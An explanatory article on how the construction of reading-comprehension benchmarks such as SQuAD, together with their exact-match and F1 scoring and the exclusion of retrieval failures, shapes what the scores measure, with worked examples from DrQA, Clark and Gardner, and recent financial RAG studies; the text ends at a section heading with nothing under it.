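# How benchmark construction assumptions shape what reading-comprehension scores measure

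## What does a reading-comprehension benchmark ask, and what does it take for granted?

A reading-comprehension benchmark is a collection of texts, questions about them and reference answers that researchers use to score computer systems. The system reads each text and answers the questions, and a program compares its answers with the references and averages the results into a single score. Such tests go back at least to 1999, when Hirschman and colleagues assembled 600 questions from reading exercises for American schoolchildren, but the format spread only after 2016, when a group at Stanford University released the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD). *On Making Reading Comprehension More Comprehensive* (Gardner, Berant and colleagues, 2019) justifies the approach with the postulate that a person or machine understands a passage if it can correctly answer arbitrary questions about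 it. A benchmark contains only a selection of questions, so what its score measures depends heavily on which questions its makers collect and how they collect them.

SQuAD tests extractive question answering, in which a system answers by copying a span (an unbroken run of words) from a supplied passage. In open-domain question answering, the system is given no passage and has to search a large collection, such as Wikipedia or the web. Open-domain systems usually combine a retriever, which searches the collection and returns a few passages, with a reader (here always software), which produces the answer from them. Because SQuAD supplies the passage, it tests only the reader.

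*QA Dataset Explosion* (Rogers, Gardner and Augenstein, 2022) traces extractive answering to the competitions that the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) began around 2000, where systems had to rank both documents and candidate answers and return the best five answers. SQuAD dropped the document search and kept only the last step, extracting an answer from a given passage.

### The making of SQuAD

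Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) built *SQuAD* to be large enough to train neural networks on and to consist of questions written by people. They randomly selected 536 of the 10,000 English Wikipedia articles ranked highest by PageRank, a measure of how heavily other pages link to a page. They then split the articles into paragraphs and discarded images, tables and any paragraph under 500 characters, which left 23,215 paragraphs.

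Crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, wrote the questions. Each worker was asked to spend four minutes on a paragraph and write up to five questions about it. After typing each question, the worker highlighted the smallest segment of the paragraph that answered it. Workers were also asked on screen to write hard questions in their own words, and the interface disabled copying and pasting. In one example, the paragraph contains the statement that precipitation "falls under gravity", the question is "What causes precipitation to fall?", and the answer is "gravity".

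At least two more workers answered each question from the development and test articles, with the paragraph in view and a suggested pace of five questions in two minutes. They could submit a question without an answer if no span in the paragraph answered it, and at least one of these workers did so for 2.6% of the questions. The finished dataset contained 107,785 question-answer pairs.

Most of the questions could be answered from a single sentence. When Rajpurkar and colleagues labelled 192 of them by hand, every one differed in wording or syntax from the sentence that held the answer, but only 13.6% required the system to combine sentences or resolve a reference between them. *Benchmarking Machine Reading Comprehension* (Sugawara, Stenetorp and Aizawa, 2021) cites a later count by Min and colleagues that put the share answerable from one sentence above 90%. Rajpurkar and colleagues' baseline,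 a simple statistical model, picked the right sentence 79.3% of the time but found the exact span for only about 40% of the questions. Much of the difficulty therefore lay in deciding where the answer began and ended.

### Exact match and F1

Two metrics score the answers. Exact match (EM) is the share of answers identical to a reference answer after the scoring program removes punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". F1 gives partial credit for overlapping words. Precision, p, is the share of the system's words that also occur in the reference, and recall, r, is the share of the reference's words that the system produced. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2pr/(p + r). If a question has several reference answers, the highest-scoring match counts.

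Rajpurkar and colleagues mention two human answers that differ only in length, "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough". If the longer one is the reference and a system returns the shorter, EM is 0 because the strings differ. Both words of the answer occur in the reference (p = 2/2 = 1), and they make up two of the reference's four words, not counting "the" (r = 2/4 = 0.5), so F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5, or 0.67. If a second worker had highlighted "monsoon trough" alone, the same answer would have scored 1 on both metrics.

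The human score on SQuAD is calculated the same way. Rajpurkar and colleagues treated one worker's answer as the prediction and the other workers' answers as references, which gave 77.0 EM and 86.8 F1. Most of the mismatches came from differences in phrase boundaries, as in the monsoon example. Stanford's leaderboard for version 1.1 lists a human score of 82.304 EM and 91.221 F1.

The first of these two numbers became briefly famous in January 2018, when a system from the Chinese company Alibaba beat it with a score of 82.44. Fortune's headline was *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do* (2018). The margin was about 13 questions on a test set of 9,533, and the system beat the human score only on exact match (EM). Two months later QANet, a system from Google Brain and Carnegie Mellon University, had reached 83.9 EM, but its F1 of 89.7 was still below the human F1. Full Fact's *Are computers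 getting better than humans at reading?* (2018) rejected the claim that computers read better than people, partly because the workers had about 24 seconds and were paid six cents per answer, and partly because the exact answer always appears in the paragraph, so a system can copy it.

### What the procedure assumes

Full Fact's second objection concerns the test more than the humans, and it generalises. By the time a system sees a SQuAD question, the people who built the dataset have already settled five things:

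1. Somebody has supplied the passage. The system never has to search for it or choose between sources.
2. The passage contains the answer. The worker had to highlight one, so a question without an answer could hardly get in. This is the answer-presence guarantee.
3. The passage is short, on average 137 tokens (roughly, words and punctuation marks).
4. The question came from the passage. Its author had just read the answer and wanted to test somebody else. Rogers and colleagues call this a probing question, as opposed to an information-seeking one, whose author does not know the answer.
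5. One short string, or one of a few near-identical strings, is correct.

The effect of the first two can be put in simple notation. Let S be the situation in which the system has the right passage and the answer is present in it. A SQuAD score estimates P(correct | S), the probability of a correct answer given S. Somebody with a question of their own cares about P(correct), and the two are related as follows:

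P(correct) = P(correct | S) × P(S) + P(correct | not S) × (1 − P(S))

The original SQuAD always gives the system a passage that contains the answer, so its score doesn't measure how often a system would have such a passage in practice, or what it does without one. Suppose a reader is right 90% of the time when the passage contains the answer and 10% of the time otherwise, and a retriever finds such a passage for 60% of questions. Together they would answer 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58% of questions correctly, although the reader's benchmark score is 90. Real scores do fall when the system has to find the passage itself. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) observed that extractive systems tend to make unreliable guesses when the answer is missing, and introduced SQuAD 2.0 to test for this.

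P(correct | S) is still a reasonable quantity to measure. Sugawara and colleagues call the relevant standard construct validity, a term from psychological testing, and it applies to how a score is interpreted. A score of 90 can be a good estimate of how well a system locates answers in Wikipedia paragraphs but a poor estimate of how often it will answer a user correctly.

### How the guarantee became a standard

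SQuAD's assumptions spread to other datasets in 2019, when the organisers of the workshop on Machine Reading for Question Answering (MRQA) ran a shared task, a competition in which every team faces the same test. They converted 18 existing datasets to a common format modelled on SQuAD. In *MRQA 2019 Shared Task*, Fisch, Talmor and colleagues (2019) required every answer to appear as a span of tokens in the passage, and they cut off each passage after its first 800 tokens, even if it joined several documents.

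The second rule saved computing power. The organisers gave four reasons for the first. Metrics for extractive answers are more stable than metrics for free-form ones. Multiple-choice questions are easy to convert into extractive ones, while the reverse requires inventing convincing wrong options. Many popular benchmarks were already extractive. Finally, unanswerable questions, whose answers the supplied text does not support, are hard to synthesise reliably for datasets that lack them. The organisers had tried to generate them through distant supervision, which labels passages by whether they contain the answer's words, without human checking, and found it too noisy.

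These are reasons of convenience, and fair ones, since the organisers wanted to find out whether systems trained on some datasets would cope with others. They also stated plainly that the task did not test unanswerable or open-domain questions. But the conversion took the guarantee into datasets that had been built without it:

- NewsQA, a set of questions about CNN articles, included some that the article did not answer. The organisers discarded them.
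- Natural Questions consists of real queries to Google, which annotators had tried to answer from a whole Wikipedia page. The organisers kept only the queries with a short answer and supplied the part of the page that an annotator had marked as sufficient, 153 tokens on average.
- The TREC questions came with no passage. The organisers ran a retriever and supplied a document only if the answer turned up within the first 800 tokens of one of the top five results.

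In the TREC case a search did take place, and its failures never reached the test.

Ten teams entered, and the best system averaged 72.5 F1 on the 12 datasets held back for evaluation, 10.7 points above the organisers' baseline. Every question in the competition had an answer in its passage. However, most systems could not process 800 tokens at once and read the passage through a sliding window, so many windows contained no answer. A team from Apple found that training on examples without an answer raised its scores, by up to 4 F1 on the datasets it had trained on.

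SQuAD is still in use. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open language model, includes it in the main evaluation suite. The 7-billion-parameter version scores 93.5, and eleven other models of similar size score between 86.0 and 93.4. On DROP, a dataset of questions that require counting and arithmetic, the same twelve models score between 37.1 and 73.0. *Byte Language Models* (2026), which compares models that read raw bytes with models that read word fragments, replaces SQuAD's extraction task with a choice among several candidate answers. The model assigns a probability to each candidate, and the most probable one counts as its choice. The correct answer therefore appears in a short list as well as in the passage.

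### The case for the design

The most obvious argument for SQuAD's design is that it is cheap. At the advertised rate of four minutes per paragraph and $9 an hour, its 23,215 paragraphs took about 1,550 hours of work and cost about $14,000 in wages, or 13 cents a question, excluding the extra answers and any platform fees. Scoring costs almost nothing because a script does it. Two laboratories that run the script on the same answers also get the same score.

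The construction procedure also gives similar scores when it is repeated. Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, repeated it four years later with the same worker interface, the same instructions and new articles from the same list of 10,000. They then ran more than 100 leaderboard systems on the new questions. Scores differed from the old ones by 1.5 F1 on average, and nothing suggested that years of competition on one hidden test set had inflated the old scores. This means that P(correct | S) on Wikipedia is a real and stable property of a system.

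The systems' scores depend on the passages coming from Wikipedia, though. Miller and colleagues also used the same method to build test sets from other kinds of text, still guaranteeing that each passage contained the answer. The systems lost 3.8 F1 points on New York Times articles, 14.0 on Reddit posts and 17.4 on Amazon product reviews. The human baseline, for which the researchers answered the questions themselves, lost 0.1, 2.9 and 3.0 points respectively.

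One argument for leaving retrieval out of a benchmark is that doing so isolates reading. When an open-domain system gives a wrong answer, the retriever may have missed the passage or the reader may have misread it, and the final score does not separate the two. Gardner and colleagues define machine reading comprehension as answering one question about one coherent passage, and they exclude retrieval because it requires additional capabilities. Fisch and colleagues likewise describe what they left out as "important but orthogonal challenges".

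Gardner and colleagues dispute that these challenges are orthogonal in the case of the answer-presence guarantee. They argue that most of the shortcuts in existing datasets arise because the system can assume that the passage contains the answer. If a question begins "What year" and the passage mentions a single year, the system can return that year and ignore the rest of the question. They describe span extraction as effectively multiple choice, with about 100 options and often far fewer plausible ones. The system has to find the best candidate but never has to check that it answers the question, though such checking is arguably part of reading. In a talk at the MRQA workshop, Gardner (2019) concluded that the benchmarks of the time would not convince a reasonable researcher that machines can read.

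The argument from isolation therefore supports the first assumption, that the passage is supplied, much better than the second, that the passage contains the answer. Supplying the passage removes search and leaves reading, but guaranteeing that it contains the answer removes some of the reading as well. A benchmark can supply a passage without making that guarantee.

Rogers and colleagues point out that the span format also limits questions to those that a phrase in the text can answer. This makes it hard to ask about interpretation, the author's intentions or anything the text implies without stating.

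### Whether string matching understates ability

The first four assumptions make the task easier than most real uses. The fifth can make it harder, because a system that gives the right answer in other words loses marks. Language models that write full sentences have made this a serious problem. In an example from *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (2026), the reference answer is "Sweden" and the reply "The country is Sweden" gets an F1 of 0.40. Under SQuAD's rule, which drops "The", it would get 0.50. On LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long personal conversations, changing only the prompt's wording raised one model's average F1 from 18.7 to 52.9.

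Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, measured the effect on four reading datasets, with about 1,000 questions from each. SQuAD was not among them, since they wanted datasets on which scores still had room to rise. Eight language models answered the questions with the passage in their input. Other models then acted as judges, each receiving the question, the reference and the answer and deciding whether the answer was correct. To check the judges, two of the researchers graded 1,288 answers by hand. Exact match correlated with the human verdicts at 0.22 and F1 at 0.40, while the best judge, Qwen 2.5 72B, reached 0.85. On DROP, the three measures gave these scores for four of the models:

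| Model | EM | F1 | Judge (Qwen 2.5 72B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.1 | 8.8 | 60.6 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 18.1 | 27.1 | 48.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.0 | 45.1 | 58.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 34.2 | 50.8 | 83.3 |

String matching understates the performance of all four models, by amounts different enough to change their ranking. Mixtral is last by a wide margin on exact match but second according to the judge. The two Llama models are level on exact match but more than 24 points apart in the judge's scores.

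The prompt explains some of this gap. Ho and colleagues told the models to reason step by step and put the answer in brackets, but did not ask for the shortest span. The systems on the SQuAD leaderboard, by contrast, could return only a span and had trained on thousands of examples of the expected length. EM therefore understates the performance of today's general-purpose models much more than it could have for the systems of 2018, and a low EM score from a chat model is weak evidence that it misread anything.

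The judge's correlation with the human graders fell to 0.35 on questions about people's occupations, mostly because it was more lenient than they were when an answer listed more or fewer jobs than the reference did. The judge also relies on the reference answers, but Ho and colleagues had to set aside 39 of the 200 questions they sampled for grading by hand because the reference answer was wrong.

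## How far does the score fall when the system must find the passage itself?

In 2017, a year after SQuAD came out, researchers at Stanford and Facebook put its questions to a system without supplying the paragraphs. The system, DrQA, had to search English Wikipedia instead. Chen, Fisch and colleagues (2017), in *Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions*, reported its EM score in three settings:

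- 69.5 when it received the paragraph, as in the ordinary SQuAD test
- 49.4 when it received the right article but had to find the paragraph
- 27.1 when it received only the question and had to search about five million articles

DrQA's reader was a small recurrent neural network, which processes text word by word, and today's language models are far better at reading comprehension. The experiment is still useful because the questions and reference answers stayed the same throughout, so nearly all of the 42-point fall comes from taking the passage away.

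### Where DrQA lost its points

DrQA's retriever represents the question and every article as a list of word counts, with more weight on rare words than on common ones (a method called TF-IDF). It also counts pairs of neighbouring words. It returns the five articles whose weighted counts best match the question's. The reader gives each token in each paragraph of these articles one score as a possible start of the answer and another as a possible end. The system returns the span with the best combined score in any paragraph.

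Missed retrieval, which leaves the reader with no answer to copy, accounts for roughly 15 of the 42 points DrQA lost on SQuAD when it had to find the passage itself. For 77.8% of the questions, the answer's words appeared in at least one of the five retrieved articles. If the reader had kept its accuracy of 69.5% on those questions, the system would have scored 0.778 × 69.5, or about 54. It scored 27.1, so it lost the other 27 points on questions where the retrieved articles contained the answer's words.

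DrQA can only copy answers from the text it retrieves, so practically all its correct answers must come from the 77.8% of questions where that text contained the answer. On those questions, it was right about 35% of the time (27.1 / 77.8), which is about half the reader's score on SQuAD.

In the middle setting, DrQA was given the right article and didn't have to search Wikipedia, but it still lost 20 points. Chen and colleagues attribute many of these errors to "highly topical sentences", which are about the subject of the question but don't answer it. For example, SQuAD includes the question of how many provinces the Ottoman Empire contained in the 17th century. The answer is 32, but an article on the Ottoman Empire has many other numbers in it.

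The arithmetic needs two caveats. The first is that the reader used in the full search lacked some of the SQuAD reader's inputs, such as part-of-speech tags and labels for names. This matters little, because removing the tags, labels and word frequencies lowered F1 on SQuAD by 0.8, and Chen and colleagues found that the extra inputs didn't help in the full search.

The second, more serious caveat is that the 77.8% counts a retrieval as successful if the answer's words occur anywhere in the five articles, and "32" can easily occur in an article that has nothing to do with provinces. The retriever's true success rate must be lower, so missed retrieval must account for more than 15 points. But it could account for the whole fall from 69.5 to 27.1 only if the retriever had found real evidence for just 39% of the questions (27.1 / 69.5), which would make half of its recorded successes accidental.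 Even then, missed retrieval would not explain the score of 49.4, because the system always had the right article in that setting.

Questions that are unclear without their paragraph, which Chen and colleagues also blame, can't be the main explanation either. DrQA did even worse on questions that nobody had written from a paragraph. On questions from the old TREC competitions, the retriever's success rate rose to 86.0%, but a reader trained only on SQuAD answered 19.7% correctly. Training the reader on TREC questions as well raised its score to 25.7%.

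### Why the wrong paragraph wins

Clark and Gardner (2017), in *Simple and Effective Multi-Paragraph Reading Comprehension*, traced much of the problem to the way such readers learn. During training, a reader sees one paragraph at a time and gives every candidate answer a raw score. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. For a candidate a with score s(a), the probability is

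p(a) = exp(s(a)) / Σᵢ exp(s(i))

where the sum runs over all the candidates i in the paragraph. Training adjusts the reader so that the correct candidate's probability rises. (The real systems do this separately for the first and last tokens of the answer, but the logic is easier to follow with whole spans.)

Adding a constant c to every score in the paragraph multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by exp(c), which cancels, so the probabilities don't change. Scores of 4, 1 and 0 give the same probabilities as 104, 101 and 100. Training depends only on the probabilities, so it doesn't fix the general level of a paragraph's scores, and one paragraph may end up with much higher scores than another for no good reason. DrQA nevertheless chooses its answer by comparing raw scores from different paragraphs, which Clark and Gardner call "a gamble".

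They suggest a second cause, which follows directly from the answer-presence guarantee. A reader that can succeed by finding a phrase of the right type never learns to give low scores to a paragraph that has no answer. Clark and Gardner's own reader, trained in this way, made mistakes like these:

- Asked how many tree species are in the rainforest, it preferred "1,160,000", an area in square miles, to the correct "1,100" in another paragraph.
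- Asked who Warsz was, it preferred Maria Skłodowska-Curie, who was born in Warsaw, to "nobleman".
- Asked when the Members Debate is held in the Scottish Parliament, it preferred the date of a referendum in 1979 to "immediately after Decision Time".

Each wrong answer would have been a sensible guess if its paragraph had been the only one and had certainly contained the answer.

An example with invented scores shows how this happens. Paragraph A contains the correct answer, and its three candidate answers score 4, 1 and 0. Paragraph B does not contain the answer but has many phrases of the right type, and its candidates score 7, 6 and 6.

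| Candidate | Raw score | Probability within its own paragraph | Probability among all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (correct) | 4 | 0.94 | 0.03 |
| A2 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| A3 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.0005 |
| B1 | 7 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| B2 | 6 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| B3 | 6 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

In SQuAD, the reader would receive only paragraph A and give the correct answer a probability of 0.94. It would get full marks, and training would have almost nothing left to improve. In an open-domain system that compares raw scores, the same reader gives B1 a 7 and A1 a 4, so the system answers incorrectly even though the reader has read paragraph A equally well.

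Comparing the third-column probabilities instead would give the right answer here, but not always, because a paragraph's probabilities add up to 1 whether or not it contains an answer. If B's scores were 7, 1 and 0, B1 would have a probability of 0.997 within its paragraph and would again rank first.

### Training on several paragraphs at once

Clark and Gardner's most successful remedy was to change the sum at the bottom of the fraction. They trained the reader on several paragraphs from the same document, including some without the answer. The reader still processed each one separately, but the softmax ran over all their candidates together. They call this shared normalisation. For a token a in paragraph P, the probability of being the start of the answer becomes

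p(a, P) = exp(s(a, P)) / Σ_Q Σᵢ exp(s(i, Q))

where Q runs over all the sampled paragraphs and i over the tokens in each. The reader's training loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is the negative logarithm of the correct token's probability.

In the last column of the table, the correct answer's probability is only 0.03, so its loss rises from 0.07 to 3.6. The slope of the loss with respect to a wrong candidate's score equals that candidate's probability, which is 0.56 for B1 and 0.21 each for B2 and B3. Training lowers each of these scores in proportion to its slope. For the correct candidate, A1, the slope is its probability minus 1, or -0.97, so training raises its score. When the reader saw paragraph A alone, that slope was only -0.06, and B's scores did not affect training.

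The reader can solve the problem by lowering B's scores without changing their order. If all three fall by 10 points, to −3, −4 and −4, the probabilities within paragraph B stay the same, but A1's probability among all six candidates rises to 0.93.

Clark and Gardner also tested a reader that could choose "no answer" for any paragraph. It computes an extra score, z, for that option. If s(i) is a token's score as the start of the answer and g(j) a token's score as the end, the loss for a paragraph whose answer runs from token a to token b is

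−log [ ((1 − δ) exp(z) + δ exp(s(a) + g(b))) / (exp(z) + Σᵢ Σⱼ exp(s(i) + g(j))) ]

Here δ is 1 if the paragraph contains an answer and 0 if it doesn't. (Clark and Gardner print the exponents as products, but multiplying two exponentials adds their exponents.) When δ = 1, the reader reduces the loss by raising the correct span's score above the other spans' scores and above z. When δ = 0, it does so by raising z above the scores of all the spans.

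This deals with the second cause, since the reader now learns that some paragraphs contain no answer. It leaves the first cause in place, because adding a constant to z and to every span's score still leaves the probabilities unchanged. Clark and Gardner suspect that this is why the no-answer reader did worse than the shared one on long documents. They also tried joining the sampled paragraphs into one long text during training, which helped moderately. Giving every token an independent probability, with no softmax, lowered F1 by 1.7 points even on the ordinary SQuAD test.

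### Two readers with the same SQuAD score

When the paragraph was supplied, shared normalisation made almost no difference. On SQuAD's development set, the ordinary reader scored 80.8 F1, the no-answer reader 80.7 and the shared-normalisation reader 80.2, so anyone choosing by SQuAD score would have picked the ordinary reader.

Clark and Gardner then joined all of SQuAD's paragraphs from the same article into one document and gave the readers increasing numbers of paragraphs, starting with those that best matched the question. The ordinary reader's score began to fall once it read more than two paragraphs, because the extra text increased its chances of choosing a wrong answer with high confidence more than its chances of finding the right one. The shared reader kept improving and reached 72.4 F1 and 64.1 EM with fifteen paragraphs. That is only 7.9 F1 points below its score with the paragraph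 supplied, even though Clark and Gardner judged that about a tenth of SQuAD's questions make no sense without their paragraph.

These documents were cleaner than real articles, because SQuAD's makers had discarded short paragraphs and tables. On the full articles that DrQA had used, the shared reader scored 59.1 EM, about 10 points more than DrQA. Its network was different from DrQA's and slightly better, so the training method can't account for all 10 points. The comparison between Clark and Gardner's own readers is better evidence for the method, since they share an architecture. Ho, Zhou and He (2021), in *When to Fold'em*, reran the published code as a student project and found the same pattern. Their two readers scored 80.5 and 80.7 F1 with the paragraph supplied, and only the ordinary one's score fell much as paragraphs were added.

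The decline was less severe on TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions paired with web pages, where Clark and Gardner used paragraphs of up to 400 tokens. When the reader had one page that contained the answer, even the ordinary version scored higher with more text. Its score began to fall only when it had to choose among several pages, some without the answer. Clark and Gardner think SQuAD produced the worst results partly because its paragraphs are so short that a reader trained on them has little irrelevant text to learn to ignore.

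*Multi-passage BERT* (Wang, Ng and colleagues, 2019) extended the comparison to all of Wikipedia. It compared two versions of a reader based on BERT, a language model that Google had pretrained on a large amount of text. The versions differed only in that one normalised its scores within each passage and the other across all passages for the same question. The first scored 45.4 EM on SQuAD's questions and the second 51.2.

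Their experiment also helps to separate Clark and Gardner's two causes. Both BERT readers had trained on passages without an answer, where they learned to point to a special "no answer" position. The separately normalised reader still got much worse as it received more passages if the system relied on the reader's scores alone. The shared reader improved up to about ten passages and then levelled off. Scores that aren't comparable between passages can explain the first reader's decline, but a lack of training on passages without an answer can't.

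Better search helped too. Wang and colleagues cut the articles into overlapping passages of 100 words, so that an answer near the edge of one passage had its context in the next. This raised EM on their validation questions from 35.7 to 40.4. A second BERT model, which reordered the retrieved passages and contributed its own scores, raised it to 42.8. With a larger reader, the complete system scored 53.0 on the test questions, compared with 29.8 for the best version of DrQA. This was a big improvement in two years, but still about 29 points below the 82.4 that Alibaba's system scored when it was given the paragraph.

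### The fall with language models

Most current systems instead use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a retriever puts several passages into a language model's input and the model writes a single answer. The model reads the passages together and doesn't score each one separately, so Clark and Gardner's problem no longer arises in its original form. But the retriever can still miss the relevant passage, and scores still fall.

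In *Decomposing Retrieval Failures in RAG for Long-Document Financial Question Answering*, Kobeissi and Langlais (2026) ran something close to DrQA's three settings. They used FinanceBench, a set of questions about companies' filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, and a fairly small language model, Qwen 2.5 7B. On the 50 questions that ask for a financial figure, they counted an answer as correct if it contained a number within about 3% of one in the reference answer. The model got 34% right when the search covered only the correct pages, 26% when it covered the whole of the correct document, and 12% when it covered all the documents using the best standard method.

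Across all 150 questions, that method found the right document 93% of the time but only 46% of the right pages. Kobeissi and Langlais then trained a retriever to recognise relevant pages. With it, the model got 30% of the figures right when searching all the documents, more than it got with an ordinary search of the correct document alone.

Missed pages seem to explain the whole fall in this experiment. Inside the correct document, the ordinary search found 68% of the right pages for these 50 questions. The model scored 34% when given the correct pages, so multiplying by 0.68 predicts a score of 23%, close to the actual 26%. For the trained retriever, which found 81% of the pages, the prediction is 28% and the actual score was 30%. For DrQA, the same calculation predicted a score twice as high as the actual one. Fifty questions and one small model are weak evidence, since each question is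 worth two percentage points, but this is the pattern one would expect from a reader that doesn't have to compare scores across passages.

A larger test gave less clear-cut results. For *Fin-RATE*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) cut 2,472 SEC filings into chunks averaging about 2,600 words and collected 2,500 questions, each answerable from a single chunk. They first gave the models the right chunk. Then, for 500 randomly chosen questions, they instead gave the models the top five chunks from a search, trying five retrieval methods. A panel of language models judged whether each answer was fully correct. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, using the best retrieval method for each model.

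| Model | Right chunk supplied | Five retrieved chunks |
|---|---|---|
| Fin-R1 | 57.5 | 10.8 |
| GPT-5 | 43.0 | 26.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.9 | 23.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.1 | 8.2 |

Fin-R1, a model specialised in finance, had the highest score of all 17 models in the test when it received the right chunk. With retrieved chunks it came third of these four, far behind GPT-5 and Qwen. A buyer who relied on the first column would have chosen the wrong model for a system that has to search. (The 43.0 belongs to a version of GPT-5 with web search, so that row is not a perfectly controlled comparison.)

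The retrieval methods behind these results found the right chunk for only about a third of the questions. If Fin-R1 had kept its 57.5% accuracy on that third and got the rest wrong, it would have scored 20%, but it scored about 10%. It must have failed often even when its input included the right chunk, alongside four others and some 10,000 words of extra text. The same calculation gives 14% for GPT-5 and 13% for Qwen, but they scored 26% and 24%. They must have answered some questions without the chunk that Jiang and colleagues marked as the source. Another part of the filings may have stated the same figure, or it may have been in the models' training data.

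The probability of a correct answer without the right passage, P(correct | not S), isn't always close to zero. It also differs between models, which is one reason a SQuAD-style score can rank them wrongly.

The fall is similar in size for newer models on news articles. In *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-5 scored 86%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 82% and Gemini 3 Flash 78% when the input always included the right articles. The scores fell to 60%, 48% and 44% when a retriever had to find those articles among 609. The test had only 50 questions, and each needed facts from several articles, so the retriever had to find all of them.

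### When a benchmark leaves out retrieval failures

When a benchmark includes a search, its makers have to decide how to treat the questions on which the search fails. Financial Touchstone, a benchmark from the University of St. Gallen, shows how much this decision matters. It has 2,967 questions about 495 annual reports, some over 700 pages long. The questions are of six kinds and ask for such things as total revenue, cash flows or the company's legal form. Each question comes with the correct report in full, as in DrQA's middle setting, and the system has to find the right part of it.

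The retriever cuts the report into overlapping chunks of 1,000 tokens and selects the five closest in meaning to the question. In *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?*, Spörer (2026) gave the same five chunks to each of twenty language models for the benchmark's 2026 edition. Another language model compared their answers with human-written reference answers.

Spörer defines the task so that a retrieval failure counts as a failure of the whole system, but the headline accuracies exclude the questions on which retrieval failed. Without those questions, Claude Opus 4.6 scores highest at 88.4%, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 86.7% and Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, at 83.5%. All three exceed the human accuracy of 82.8%.

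The paper also contains the figures needed to put the excluded questions back. Retrieval failed on 575 of the 2,967 questions, or 19.4%. The twenty models together answered 77.9% of questions correctly when the five chunks were sufficient and 12.0% when they weren't. The formula from the previous section then gives

P(correct) = 0.806 × 77.9% + 0.194 × 12.0% = 65.1%

The raw counts give the same result. Twenty models failed in 20,682 of 59,340 attempts, so 65.1% were correct. Excluding retrieval failures therefore raises the average score by almost 13 points.

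The same calculation is possible for the three leading models. Spörer reports that when retrieval failed, the two Claude models answered 12–13% of questions correctly, and four models including Kimi answered 20–29% correctly.

| | Accuracy without retrieval failures (%) | Estimated accuracy on all questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.4 | 74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.7 | 72 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 83.5 | 71–73 |
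| All twenty models | 77.9 | 65 |

The human figure of 82.8% belongs in the second column because the annotators had to find the information in the reports themselves, and the figure includes questions on which they looked in the wrong place. Spörer explicitly calls it an end-to-end figure. Compared on equal terms, the best system is about nine points below the annotators instead of nearly six points above them, and the order of the top three is no longer clear. However, the annotators had favourable conditions because they worked on the task full time for several weeks and were told to double-check every answer.

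Excluding retrieval failures is reasonable when comparing the models with one another. They all received the same chunks, so the retriever's mistakes are little evidence of which model understands financial text best. But the exclusion makes the score misleading when it is compared with a human score or used to predict how often the system will be right.

Two details of the grading affect these numbers. Claude Opus 4.6 judged sixteen of the twenty models, including itself, although other judges agreed with 89–94% of the verdicts in a sample of 100. The judge also counted retrieval as a failure if the chunks lacked any part of the full reference answer, a much stricter test than DrQA's, which only required the answer's words to appear. This strictness helps explain how the models could still answer 12% of the questions correctly when retrieval failed, since incomplete chunks sometimes contain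 the main figure.

The retriever was deliberately simple, and a better one would reduce the 19.4%. Spörer tried ten chunks instead of five and a second ranking step, but saw no improvement that justified the extra computation. *New Benchmark shows* (2025), a University of St. Gallen press release about the benchmark's first edition, describes a more elaborate method in which a language model first builds a map of the facts in each report. This method raised the accuracy of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by 2.1 percentage points, but also raised the model's rate of invented information by 6.1.

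According to the press release, retrieval causes two-thirds of all errors. In the 2026 edition the share is 48.9%, which Spörer attributes to the addition of more models with weaker comprehension. These models make more comprehension errors, so retrieval's share of the total falls even if the retriever hasn't improved.

Even the 48.9% overstates what a perfect retriever would achieve, because the models would still get some of the 575 failed questions wrong when given the right page. If they answered those questions as well as they answered the rest, their overall accuracy would be 77.9%, and failures would drop 37%, from 20,682 to about 13,100.

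## What difference does it make that question writers saw the passage?

SQuAD's crowdworkers wrote every question with the passage in view, so they knew its wording and subject even when they used their own words. Their questions therefore share more words with the passage than questions from people who hadn't seen it would, which makes the answers easier to find. Some questions also refer to things that only the passage explains, so they make no sense without it.

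### Borrowed words

In *ReQA*, Ahmad, Constant and colleagues (2019) turned SQuAD and Natural Questions into retrieval tests and measured how much each question overlaps with the sentence that contains its answer. On average, 31.7% of the tokens in a SQuAD question also occur in that sentence. The figure is 24.3% for Natural Questions, whose questions come from people who typed them into Google.

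The difference looks small partly because this count includes words such as "the" and "of", which appear in almost any sentence. In *TyDi QA*, Clark, Choi and colleagues (2020) left out the 100 most frequent tokens and counted matches within a window of 200 characters around the answer. A sample of SQuAD questions shared an average of 1.52 tokens with that window, compared with 0.38 for the English questions in TyDi QA, whose writers had not seen the answer.

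An experiment on DrQA's reader shows how useful shared words can be. The reader had two inputs that compared the paragraph with the question. One marked every paragraph word that also occurred in the question, ignoring capitals and word endings. The other measured how close each paragraph word was in meaning to the question's words, so that "car" could match "vehicle". Chen and colleagues removed these inputs and measured F1 on SQuAD:

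- 78.8 for the full reader
- 77.3 without either one of the two inputs
- 59.4 without both

Either input can do most of the other's work, since identical words are also close in meaning. Losing both costs 19.4 points.

This is good evidence that the reader relied on matching words, but weaker evidence that SQuAD's questions are unusual. Without the two inputs, DrQA has no information about the question until the last step, when it compares each word of the paragraph with a single summary of the question. A reader built like that would probably do badly on any dataset. Finding out what difference it makes that the writers saw the passage requires comparing datasets.

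### Keyword search and learned search

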